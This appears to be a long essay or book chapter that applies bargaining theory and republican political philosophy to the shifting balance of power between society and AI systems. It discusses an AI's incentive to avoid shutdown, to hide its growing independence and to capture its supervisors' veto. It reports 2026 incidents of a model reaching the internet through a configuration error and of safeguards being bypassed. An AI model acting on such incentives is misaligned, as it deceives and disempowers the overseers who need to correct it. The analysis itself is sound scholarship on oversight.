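Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same arithmetic lies behind several kinds of conflict. The rising party can offer at most everything there is to share now, plus whatever remains later after it takes what its new strength assures it. If the declining party can secure more than that by fighting, it will fight. Powell also compares the shift in power with the surplus from cooperation, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure by itself. Conflict follows if one side's assured payoff rises from one period to the next by more than this surplus.

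In the example, the AI can be sure of only −60 if society acts this year. If we count its later bargaining share as assured, it can be sure of 9 × 80 = 720 from next year, a shift of 780. Ten years of cooperation are worth 1,000, and society can secure 300 by replacing the AI, so the surplus is 1,000 − 300 + 60 = 760. The shift exceeds the surplus by 20, so the AI's best offer falls short by 20.

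### What the result depends on

Enforcement would change the result. Suppose a bank that the AI could not influence held a deposit of 70, and gave it to society if the AI paid less than 27.8. Paying only 20 would save the AI about 70 over nine years, but it would lose the deposit, so it would gain nothing by breaking its promise. If the other party is an operator, a court can do much the same by enforcing a long contract against the company's assets. The commitment problem is worst when an AI or a company has become too strong for any court to hold to its promises.

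Society could also solve the problem if it could commit to refusing anything below 27.8 next year. The AI would rather give society that much than lose its whole share in a stoppage. But society would lose 60 in that stoppage, so the AI has little reason to believe society would refuse.

The choice also depends on how far ahead people look. Over six years, keeping the AI gives society 150 and replacing it gives 140. Over seven years, replacing it gives more, 180 against 170. A government that thinks only about the next election, or that discounts the future heavily, would therefore keep the AI. If it gives each year's benefits 90 per cent of the weight of the previous year's, the two choices are almost exactly equal over ten years.

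Society also needs a good enough substitute. If the new system were worth less than about 32 a year, society would do better to keep the old one. If the attempt to replace the AI might fail, leaving society with a year's stoppage and then 20 a year, it would need at least a 61 per cent chance of success to be worth trying.

Finally, society has to be fairly sure that the shift is coming. If the AI stayed dependent, keeping it would bring 500 over ten years, so society would lose 200 by replacing it. If the shift did come, society would lose only 70 by having waited. On these numbers, society should replace the AI only if it thinks the shift is at least 74 per cent likely. Someone who shares Timothy Lee's doubts about self-sufficient AI would wait.

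### What each side has reason to do meanwhile

Society has less reason to act early if it prepares to manage without the AI. If by next year it would lose 44 in a stoppage instead of 60, its share would be 28 a year even against a self-sufficient AI, and it could safely wait. If it lets its dependence grow, it has more reason to act now. For each extra unit it would lose in a stoppage, society loses one unit if it replaces the AI this year, but five over ten years if it keeps the AI, because its share falls by half a unit every year.

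The AI, or its operator, has reason to reassure people that the shift isn't coming, and would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Japanese commanders thought they had an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Japan would lose. The Japanese couldn't correct this by announcing how good their army was, since the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plans would have spoilt the attack. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare to fight.

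An AI that hid its growing independence might likewise avoid replacement this year, but next year people might not believe it could survive a stoppage. They would then refuse its terms and cause a stoppage that neither side wanted. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's two explanations to AI and expects both problems to be unusually severe. His reasons are that AI capabilities are hard to measure and may increase suddenly, and that the systems' inner workings are hard to interpret.

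### The incentive to reduce a human veto

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not a bargain is likely. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) applies this reasoning to what he calls the human veto, the power to change, suspend or end an AI's goal. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervenes, but there is a one-in-ten chance that people will intervene and reduce that by 40. It then expects to achieve only 96, so it would gain up to 4 by removing the chance of intervention.

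The argument assumes that the agent maximises what it expects to achieve, and that its goal takes time and requires it to keep running. It also assumes that the agent doesn't think an intervention could teach it anything about its goal or correct its mistakes. An agent that values correction, like the robot that lets a human switch it off because she may know better, has reason to preserve the veto. The argument also doesn't apply to Thornley's agents, which have no preference between lives of different lengths.

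Clark concedes that the basic claim is nearly true by definition if the conditions hold. Nobody has shown how many real systems satisfy them. The argument also establishes only that an agent has an incentive to reduce the veto. The agent may still comply if it finds that every way of doing so would sacrifice too much or be too risky.

Human control of an AI agent's inputs is a disadvantage to the agent. But if what people supply is worth 30 to it and their veto sets it back by 4, it would be worse off without them, even if it could get rid of them without effort or risk. This is the restraint that reciprocal power is supposed to provide. Clark notes that what people supply becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more capable, and that the agent's dependence on humanity doesn't protect the few people who actually hold the veto. An AI could need the world's electricity workers without needing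 the engineers who supervise it.

Even an AI that only tried to be helpful could weaken the human veto, by becoming so useful that people hesitated to stop it. Companies weaken governments' power over them in the same way when they become "too big to fail."

An aligned agent, one that pursues what people actually want, also makes people less likely to intervene, because it earns their trust. Clark distinguishes this trust from capture by what has happened to the people in charge. They trust the agent if they can still stop it, see accurately what it is doing and choose not to intervene, but it has captured them if it has damaged their information, their options or their ability to act together. Interventions would fall in both cases, so a hospital whose engineers hadn't intervened for three years would need to check what they knew about the system before treating that record as reassuring.

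Clark argues that an AI that cares about human welfare could avoid harming people in general and still find it worthwhile to manage the few who supervise it, and so capture their veto. He guesses that AI companies and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the AI added up everyone's welfare and counted a captured veto as a loss only to those 20,000, the loss would be tiny. But republicans would count it as a loss to everyone who lives under the AI, because nobody could hold it to account any longer. Clark recognises that, on this understanding of welfare, the loss is no longer small just because the supervisors are few.

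### Could trade keep the peace?

Threats won't restrain an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein propose giving such an AI something to lose. They argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They think these rights would make people safer, and their case doesn't rest on AI consciousness or welfare.

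Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are moderately powerful, can plan ahead and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer has every reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's. The AI has reason to resist. They model this conflict as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

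If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, because 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. Both therefore attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders, and they acknowledge that different payoffs would produce a different game.

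Giving AIs a right not to be switched off would not reliably help on its own. People would lose whatever the right gave the AI, so they would be tempted to repeal it. The right also works only for some payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 to people instead of 5,000, they would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience as good for the AI as war. That would leave them with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. The commitment problem makes matters worse, because people who expect the AI to grow stronger have reason to strike before it does.

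A peace treaty wouldn't work either, since the victim of a serious breach might not survive to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people promise an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the total value of these exchanges would eventually exceed what either side could gain by attacking. If trade added 500 a year (an invented figure) to each side's 3,000, peace would be worth more than a successful attack from the fifth year on.

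Property would also make it possible to punish an AI. An AI with wealth can pay a fine, and people could threaten a fine more credibly than a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein think AI rights are necessary for most laws that would apply to AIs directly.

Fearon also uses the example of two gunslingers, and points out that repeated dealings can't keep the peace between them because the first shot may end the relationship. Salib and Goldstein's answer is to make peace more valuable to each side than a successful attack. If future trade is worth that much to both, neither needs to rely on the other's promise.

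### A trading partner the AI no longer needs

In the ten-year example, cooperation was always worth 100 a year. If a more capable AI instead makes it worth 200 from next year, then even if a stoppage still costs the AI nothing, the joint gain from agreeing is 200 + 60 = 260. Society's share is −60 + 130 = 70, more than it gets now. A rise to 116 would be enough to remove society's reason to replace the AI. Growth can therefore solve the commitment problem, as Salib and Goldstein hope.

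But society's share depends on the AI needing people to produce the 200. If the AI could produce 100 of it alone, the joint gain would be 160 and society's share would fall back to −60 + 80 = 20. If it could produce 190 alone, the joint gain would be 70 and society's share would be −60 + 35 = −25, so people would be paying the AI 25 a year to avoid a stoppage, even during a large economic boom.

Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs became better at every task, they might still gain by leaving the less valuable ones to people, an idea economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can check an invoice in a minute and a person takes an hour. If the AI could earn $50 by spending that minute on something else, it would pay a person up to $50 to check the invoice.

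Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both people and AI, but not that people would earn enough to live on. It can support human wages only while the AI's time is scarce. If anyone can start another copy for ten cents a minute, and that copy does a person's hour of work in a minute, the person's hour is worth only ten cents. The present shortage of chips keeps computing time expensive, so it may protect human wages for a while.

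People who could no longer sell their labour might still own land, power stations and shares, and live on the income. But property is secure only if the strongest party has a reason to respect it. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI's main reason is the trade it would lose by attacking. An AI that gained more from using land or a power station itself than from trading with the owner would no longer have that reason, but it might still respect the owner's property if a court could restrain it or if it needed to reassure other owners.

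What the two sides trade can also change the balance of power between them. Fearon discusses disputes over territory that is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Computing power may have the same effect in a bargain with an AI as the islands would have had, because an AI can use it to become more capable. Money may too, if the AI is allowed to spend it on its own generators. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to become more dangerous, and argue that where the rights made any difference, they would on balance reduce the danger. That seems more likely if the AI is paid in things that it values but that don't make it less dependent on people.

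They also appeal to evidence that countries that trade with each other are less likely to fight. But Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war the next year. The political scientist Dale Copeland has argued that expected future trade matters more than present trade. If he is right, current trade gives little reassurance to a party that expects its partner to stop needing it.

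### Slow change, a sudden jump or a deliberate halt

The way power shifts may matter as much as how far it shifts. Suppose cooperation remains worth 100 a year, while society's share falls evenly from 50 this year to 20 in the tenth. Over those ten years, society gets 350 by waiting and 300 by replacing the AI at once. Over twenty years, if its share stays at 20 after the tenth, it gets 550 by waiting and 700 by replacing the AI. A slow decline therefore removes the reason to act early only if society has a fairly short horizon or uses the time to improve its terms. It can improve them while it is still able to replace the AI, because the AI must then keep offering enough to make waiting the better choice.

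Renegotiation can keep the peace without preserving the balance. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, two states bargain over territory, and each concession makes the stronger state stronger. If small concessions have only small effects, the states never fight. The stronger state keeps demanding the most that the weaker one will concede without fighting. The weaker state may eventually give up a great deal, though it had no better choice at any point.

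Britain kept good relations with the United States around 1900, even though the Americans had overtaken it. It gave way over the Panama Canal and the Alaskan border and withdrew much of its fleet from the Caribbean. But Britain was still a great power with an empire, and the Americans had reasons to want its friendship. A hospital that had gradually handed all its logistics to an AI might have less to offer the AI.

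A sudden jump in power leaves no time to renegotiate. Powell shows that bargaining in Fearon's model can break down if conceding one thing, such as a mountain pass, greatly changes the odds of winning. He also considers a single shift in power between states that care enough about the future. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining side will fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. An AI might reach a similar threshold when it first becomes able to repair its own power supply.

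If people saw such a jump coming, they would have reason to replace the AI before it happened, and the AI would have reason to stop them. If they didn't see it coming, their share would fall to 20, perhaps without any conflict. Other governments might also act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's argument to states that expect a rival to build superintelligence first, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A country could therefore attack another's data centres even if nobody there was in dispute with the AI.

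People could instead stop the shift at a level where each side still needs the other. The rising party may also benefit from this. Fearon points out that a growing state can avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. In the ten-year example, an AI that remained dependent enough to lose about 16 in a stoppage would give society about 28 a year in ordinary bargaining. It wouldn't have to promise anything, and society would have no reason to replace it. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities to make war less likely.

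The halt would have to cover more than the AI's capabilities. Society could become more dependent on an AI that never improved, because human staff forgot how to do the work. The AI's remaining dependence on society would also have to be hard to remove and safe to maintain. For example, forbidding backup generators would keep a data centre dependent on the grid, but a storm that cut the power could then stop the hospital's ambulances. Requiring human approval for each new power plant or chip order would be less dangerous for patients.

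Keeping the balance would also cost something every year. Powell observes that even when power isn't shifting, states may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose a halt keeps society's share at 50 for ten years but requires inspections, reserves and trained staff. The halt is better than replacing the AI only if these measures cost less than 20 a year. Over a much longer period, that limit falls towards 10, because a society that had replaced the AI would be getting 40 a year.

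A company or country that stopped developing more capable AI alone would give up its benefits while rivals continued. For all of them to stop together, each would need to know that the others had stopped, and somebody would need the authority to inspect their data centres and act against any company or country that had not.

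## Does human control of AI protect the public without constitutional provision?

Society can stop an AI only through the particular people who can shut it off, and most people who depend on it are not among them. A patient in a hospital that runs on a commercial AI model has no contract with the company that makes the model, let alone with the company that rents out the chips. If those companies could cut off the service as freely as the AI could, human control of the AI's inputs would not make her any safer.

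### Who can stop an AI service

The developer can stop a service most easily, because it runs the model and can withdraw it within minutes. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. But under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

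The cloud companies that rent out the chips have contracts with the developer, so they owe its users very little. Chipmakers are even further removed from the users. Electricity companies often have a legal duty to supply, but they owe it to their customer, the data centre, and it doesn't restrict what the data centre's operator can do to the public.

Governments own little AI hardware, but they can give orders to the companies that own it. If a government misuses this power, its own citizens can vote it out, but people in other countries who use those companies' services can't.

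### Three decisions in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

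The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic objected that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. The company then added a filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of tests. The government lifted the order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* adds that Anthropic agreed to work more closely with the government on testing future models before release.

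Most users could still use Anthropic's other models. New sessions opened in the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Sessions already running in Fable 5 ended with an error, and other companies' software could no longer use it. British customers lost access too, which led Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to raise the question of technological sovereignty.

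The government may well have been right about the danger. But republicans would ask whether it could have given the same order without a good reason. The letter gave no details, so neither Anthropic nor its users could have told whether there was one.

A company made the second decision itself. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, would follow OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most that the contract provided for.

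Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Developers could still have used them in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to keep adding computing power for its own models in Cursor.

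In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the agreement strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to more capable ones. The companies have not published those rules or the price. Clubic repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

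If those guesses are right, the companies reached a deal through reciprocal power, since each had something the other wanted. The developers kept their models because the deal happened to suit them, but they had no part in making it and could have done little if it had left them out.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models used tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from those in which customers use its released models, so the pause probably affected customers very little.

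OpenAI decided when to stop training, what to repair and when to restart, and it announced the restart three weeks after it happened. In a review earlier that year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stopping was probably the right decision, but the public could not have required it, or required an outside check before the restart.

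Companies also routinely withdraw models. OpenAI will stop serving GPT-5 to other companies' software on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Programs that request GPT-5 after that date will get an error. OpenAI's recommended replacement for the smaller GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text that users send. The notice gives users time to adapt, but OpenAI chooses the date and the price.

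None of these services was indispensable. Fable 5 was three days old when it disappeared, and Cursor's users had several alternatives. The cases are better evidence of who makes such decisions than of how much harm the decisions could do.

### Could the public hold the switch?

One answer is to give the power to the public. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that this leads to a dilemma. On Pettit's theory, the state protects people from each other, and the people protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it through votes, protests and, as a last resort, revolution. If they could not resist it, the state would be their master.

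No single citizen can overthrow a government, and the people as a whole can make decisions only through the state. They have the power to resist because many of them could act together. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to rescue a swimmer none of them could reach alone, and who have the power to save him even before they join hands.

But if people who could act together already have power, they also have power over individuals. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, but none could alone. If one master is ready to attack, the slave is safe only as long as the other two refuse to help. Even if all three are kind, he still depends on their not combining against him and has reason to flatter them. In the same way, any of us could fall victim to some group of our neighbours.

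Either the mere ability to act together gives people power or it doesn't. If it does, every individual's neighbours dominate her. If it doesn't, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, and that freedom must depend partly on other people's civic virtue, meaning their willingness to restrain themselves.

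The dilemma applies to an AI that the public could shut down only by acting together. Suppose an AI service would have to close if most of its customers left, and dialysis clinics can't manage without it. If the customers have power over the operator simply because they could all leave, they have the same power over the dialysis patients, who would lose their treatment if the others left. If scattered customers have no such power, the operator can treat them all as it likes.

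Simpson also considers protection that doesn't depend on anyone's will. He thinks social norms can't provide it, because someone has to punish those who break them, but he remarks that machines perhaps could. An automatic cut-off might qualify if nobody could override it, though people would still have chosen what triggers it.

### When does a crowd have power?

Ingham and Lovett (2019) reply in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* that Simpson attributes power to groups too easily. In their view, a group can do something only when its members would do it if each cared enough.

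Suppose stopping an AI is worth 10 to each of two customers, and each loses 3 by joining the effort to stop it. The effort succeeds only if both join. If they do, each has a net gain of 7, but a customer who joins alone loses 3. Both therefore join if each expects the other to, but neither joins if each expects the other to stay out, even if stopping the AI is worth 1,000 to each. Ingham and Lovett would say that the customers can stop the AI when they expect each other to join, but not when they expect each other to stay out.

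Large groups of strangers are nearly always in the second situation. They don't know what the others want, and each may hope that the others will do the work. So the strangers in a restaurant don't dominate a person who walks in, even though they could combine to throw her out. Citizens of a well-ordered republic can overcome these obstacles, so they can control at least some public officials.

Ingham and Lovett add that an ability dominates people only if it is insufficiently constrained. Their test is whether anyone would behave differently if it became common knowledge that the person with the ability is not the type to use it. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Nobody would behave differently if it became common knowledge that a woman's flatmate isn't willing to go to prison to keep her indoors. But if a husband has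 the legal power to stop his wife from working, she may be sure that he won't use it, while employers who are less sure may not bother to recruit her. Common knowledge that he isn't the type to use it would change what those employers do, so his power dominates her.

A developer's power over hospitals would probably fail this test. If it were common knowledge that the developer would never cut off a customer without good reason, hospitals could spend less on second suppliers and would worry less about offending the developer. Applying the test is also easier than estimating how likely a cut-off is, because the test is based on what people do to protect themselves.

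The reply is a good answer to the charge that republicanism contradicts itself, but it gives the public little reassurance. Because the customers are unorganised, they neither dominate the dialysis patients nor control the AI. The copies of a single model, however, might meet Ingham and Lovett's condition without needing to organise.

Simpson could also answer that expectations change quickly. He thinks people in rich and stable countries underestimate how easily crowds form. Depositors who have left their money in a bank for years may all queue to withdraw it on the same morning, and an AI company might lose its customers just as suddenly.

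The public could gain a real ability to stop an AI, for example by forming a customers' association or by empowering a regulator to act on the public's behalf. But that ability would also be power over the dialysis patients, and something would have to constrain it.

### What rules could add

A law could list the permitted grounds for ordering a cut-off and require whoever orders one to say which ground applies. If the evidence were secret, the government could show it to a judge. Under such a law, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to fix, and users would have had some idea whether to wait for Fable 5 or move to another model.

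The law could also divide the power to give the order. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, defends an arrangement that the historian Polybius admired in ancient Rome. Rich men held the high offices, but citizens elected them and voted on the laws they proposed. Two consuls shared the highest office. An ordinary citizen could appeal to one of ten tribunes against an official's action, or demand a court hearing when an official proposed to punish him.

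Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that every state needs a single commander, because divided rulers might make inconsistent laws. Pettit agrees that a state needs a final authority, but thinks this authority can be all the parts of the state acting together, under rules that make them reach a coherent decision. He compares Bodin's followers to a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is. A regulator, a court and a parliament could likewise share control of a cut-off without any one of them controlling it alone, as long as their procedure produced a single order.

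As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose three bodies each judge whether a service is dangerous enough to stop. Each votes to stop 5 per cent of safe services and 90 per cent of dangerous ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a safe service | Chance of stopping a dangerous service |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 5% | 90% |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 97% |
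| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring two of the three votes reduces both kinds of mistake. Requiring all three protects patients from needless cut-offs but often leaves a dangerous service running. This is a version of the old complaint that too many vetoes produce gridlock, which Pettit also discusses.

Committees are also slow, so one official could have the power to order a short stop that lapses after, say, three days unless a court extends it. The Romans similarly limited emergency power by appointing a dictator for no more than six months. For a hospital, though, three days without its AI might be far too long, so the official would need to know beforehand which services had a fallback.

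Users as well as operators should be able to appeal a cut-off, because their interests differ. An operator with other products to sell might well accept a cut-off to stay on good terms with the government, while a patient may need the service back within days. Someone like a tribune could ask a court to restore the service for her while the case continued.

Rules could also impose duties on the companies that can switch an AI off. In England and Wales, water companies may not disconnect a home over an unpaid bill and have to recover the debt in some other way. The operator of an indispensable AI could have a similar duty, along with duties to give notice and to help customers move to another supplier. Cursor did get notice, but under a contract between two companies. A legal duty could protect the developers whatever the companies had agreed.

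### Public powers already in force

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can ask a provider to obey the rules, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

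This is much closer to constitutional provision than the letter that Anthropic received in June, but it does more for providers than for users. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the provider has broken the rules, but the rules give it no right to continued access to the model. And if the Commission withdrew an indispensable model, it would face the same problem as the hospital engineers, whose only switch also stops the ambulances.

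European banks have more protection against losing a supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contracts for technology that supports a critical function to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. The rule would probably cover an AI model that a bank relied on to process payments, but it doesn't cover hospitals.

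In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid. The pause affects only new connections, so it can slow the growth of AI services without interrupting existing ones. A 2025 state law also lets the grid operator make large sites that connected after that year reduce their consumption when the grid is about to fail. This power is meant to protect the electricity supply to others, and the law does not authorise its use against an AI that is mistreating its users.

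Most of these are powers to stop or limit AI, which are useful when a service is dangerous. Of the rules described here, only the banking law requires anyone to keep a service running.

### Who would enforce the rules?

Rules restrain the powerful only if someone can punish them for breaking the rules. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked why rulers who command the army ever obey a constitution. He answered that they obey when they expect citizens to act together against them if they don't. He called such a constitution self-enforcing, because no outside authority has to uphold it.

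Citizens find it hard to act together because a ruler can mistreat some of them and reward the rest. An AI operator could do the same to its customers. Suppose the operator overcharges hospitals by 3 a year. It would give way if hospitals and banks both threatened to leave, but making the threat costs each group 1. If the hospitals threatened alone, the threat would fail and they would lose 4, the overcharge plus the cost of the threat. The banks save 1 by staying out, so the operator can exploit the hospitals as long as it treats the banks well. The next year, it may exploit the banks and treat the hospitals well.

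Both groups would be better off if they always defended each other. If the operator expected that, it wouldn't overcharge either of them, and neither would have to pay the 1. But they need to agree on what counts as overcharging. The hospitals may see a price rise as an abuse while the banks think it reflects the operator's higher expenses. A written limit settles the question in advance, so each group knows when the other will act.

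Weingast's main historical case is England, where in the 1680s the Crown could violate one party's rights while the other party supported it. After James II turned against his Tory supporters, they joined the Whigs to remove him in 1688. The settlement that followed set out in writing what a king may not do.

In Ingham and Lovett's terms, a written rule can turn people who could act together into a group that would do so. Constitutional provision and reciprocal power depend on each other. Without the rule, customers wouldn't know when to act, and if they had no way to hurt the operator, it could ignore the rule.

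The European Commission's powers show this dependence. Its fines work against companies that earn a lot of money in Europe. A company could avoid future fines by leaving, and if Europe could manage without its AI, leaving would mostly hurt the company. But if hospitals across Europe relied on that AI, the company's threat to leave would be stronger than the Commission's threat to expel it. Officials might then enforce the law leniently or not at all, even though its text hadn't changed. A society that keeps a fallback ready therefore also protects its ability to enforce its laws.

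### When the AI is more capable than its overseers

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that institutions could restrain an AI far more capable than people. In the case he considers, a superintelligent AI has authority over a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

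When an existing institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this prescription "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in capability. A new mandate or committee would leave that gap unchanged. The law could still give people the right to override the AI, but Rost thinks that right is of little use if they can't exercise it in practice.

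Rost compares the AI with a central bank. The bank may keep its reasoning secret, but a parliamentary committee can still question its governor and politicians can replace her. If one check is weak, the others may still work. But all of them require overseers who can judge how well the bank is doing, so he expects them all to fail for an AI that nobody can evaluate.

Dividing authority among three bodies would lose much of its benefit if all three relied on the same AI to tell them how dangerous a service was. The three bodies in the numerical example did better than one because they made their mistakes independently. If they shared an AI, they would tend to make the same mistakes. In the worst case, two votes would be no better than one, and the AI could deceive all three bodies with one false assessment.

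Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't follow because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow. Better tools might solve the first problem, and he says his assessment would change substantially if that were the only one. He suggests limiting an AI's authority to matters where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another. If AI systems check one another, people would need some way to know that the systems weren't cooperating against them.

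The argument is strongest for an AI that people could no longer stop. While an AI still needs people for electricity and repairs, part of its power comes from their having no substitute for it, which institutions can address by paying for a fallback or requiring a second supplier. People don't have to be as clever as the AI to cut off its electricity, but they do have to know when to do it. Rost's worry applies to that judgment long before superintelligence, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

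Human control of the inputs therefore helps the institutions enforce their decisions. If a court orders an AI to restore deliveries to a hospital, it can enforce the order by taking money from the operator or by having technicians reduce the AI's computing power. The technicians also need the court, because without it they would be deciding for themselves which patients to put at risk. If the AI came to supply its own electricity and repairs, the court could still issue the order, but there might be no technicians left who could enforce it.
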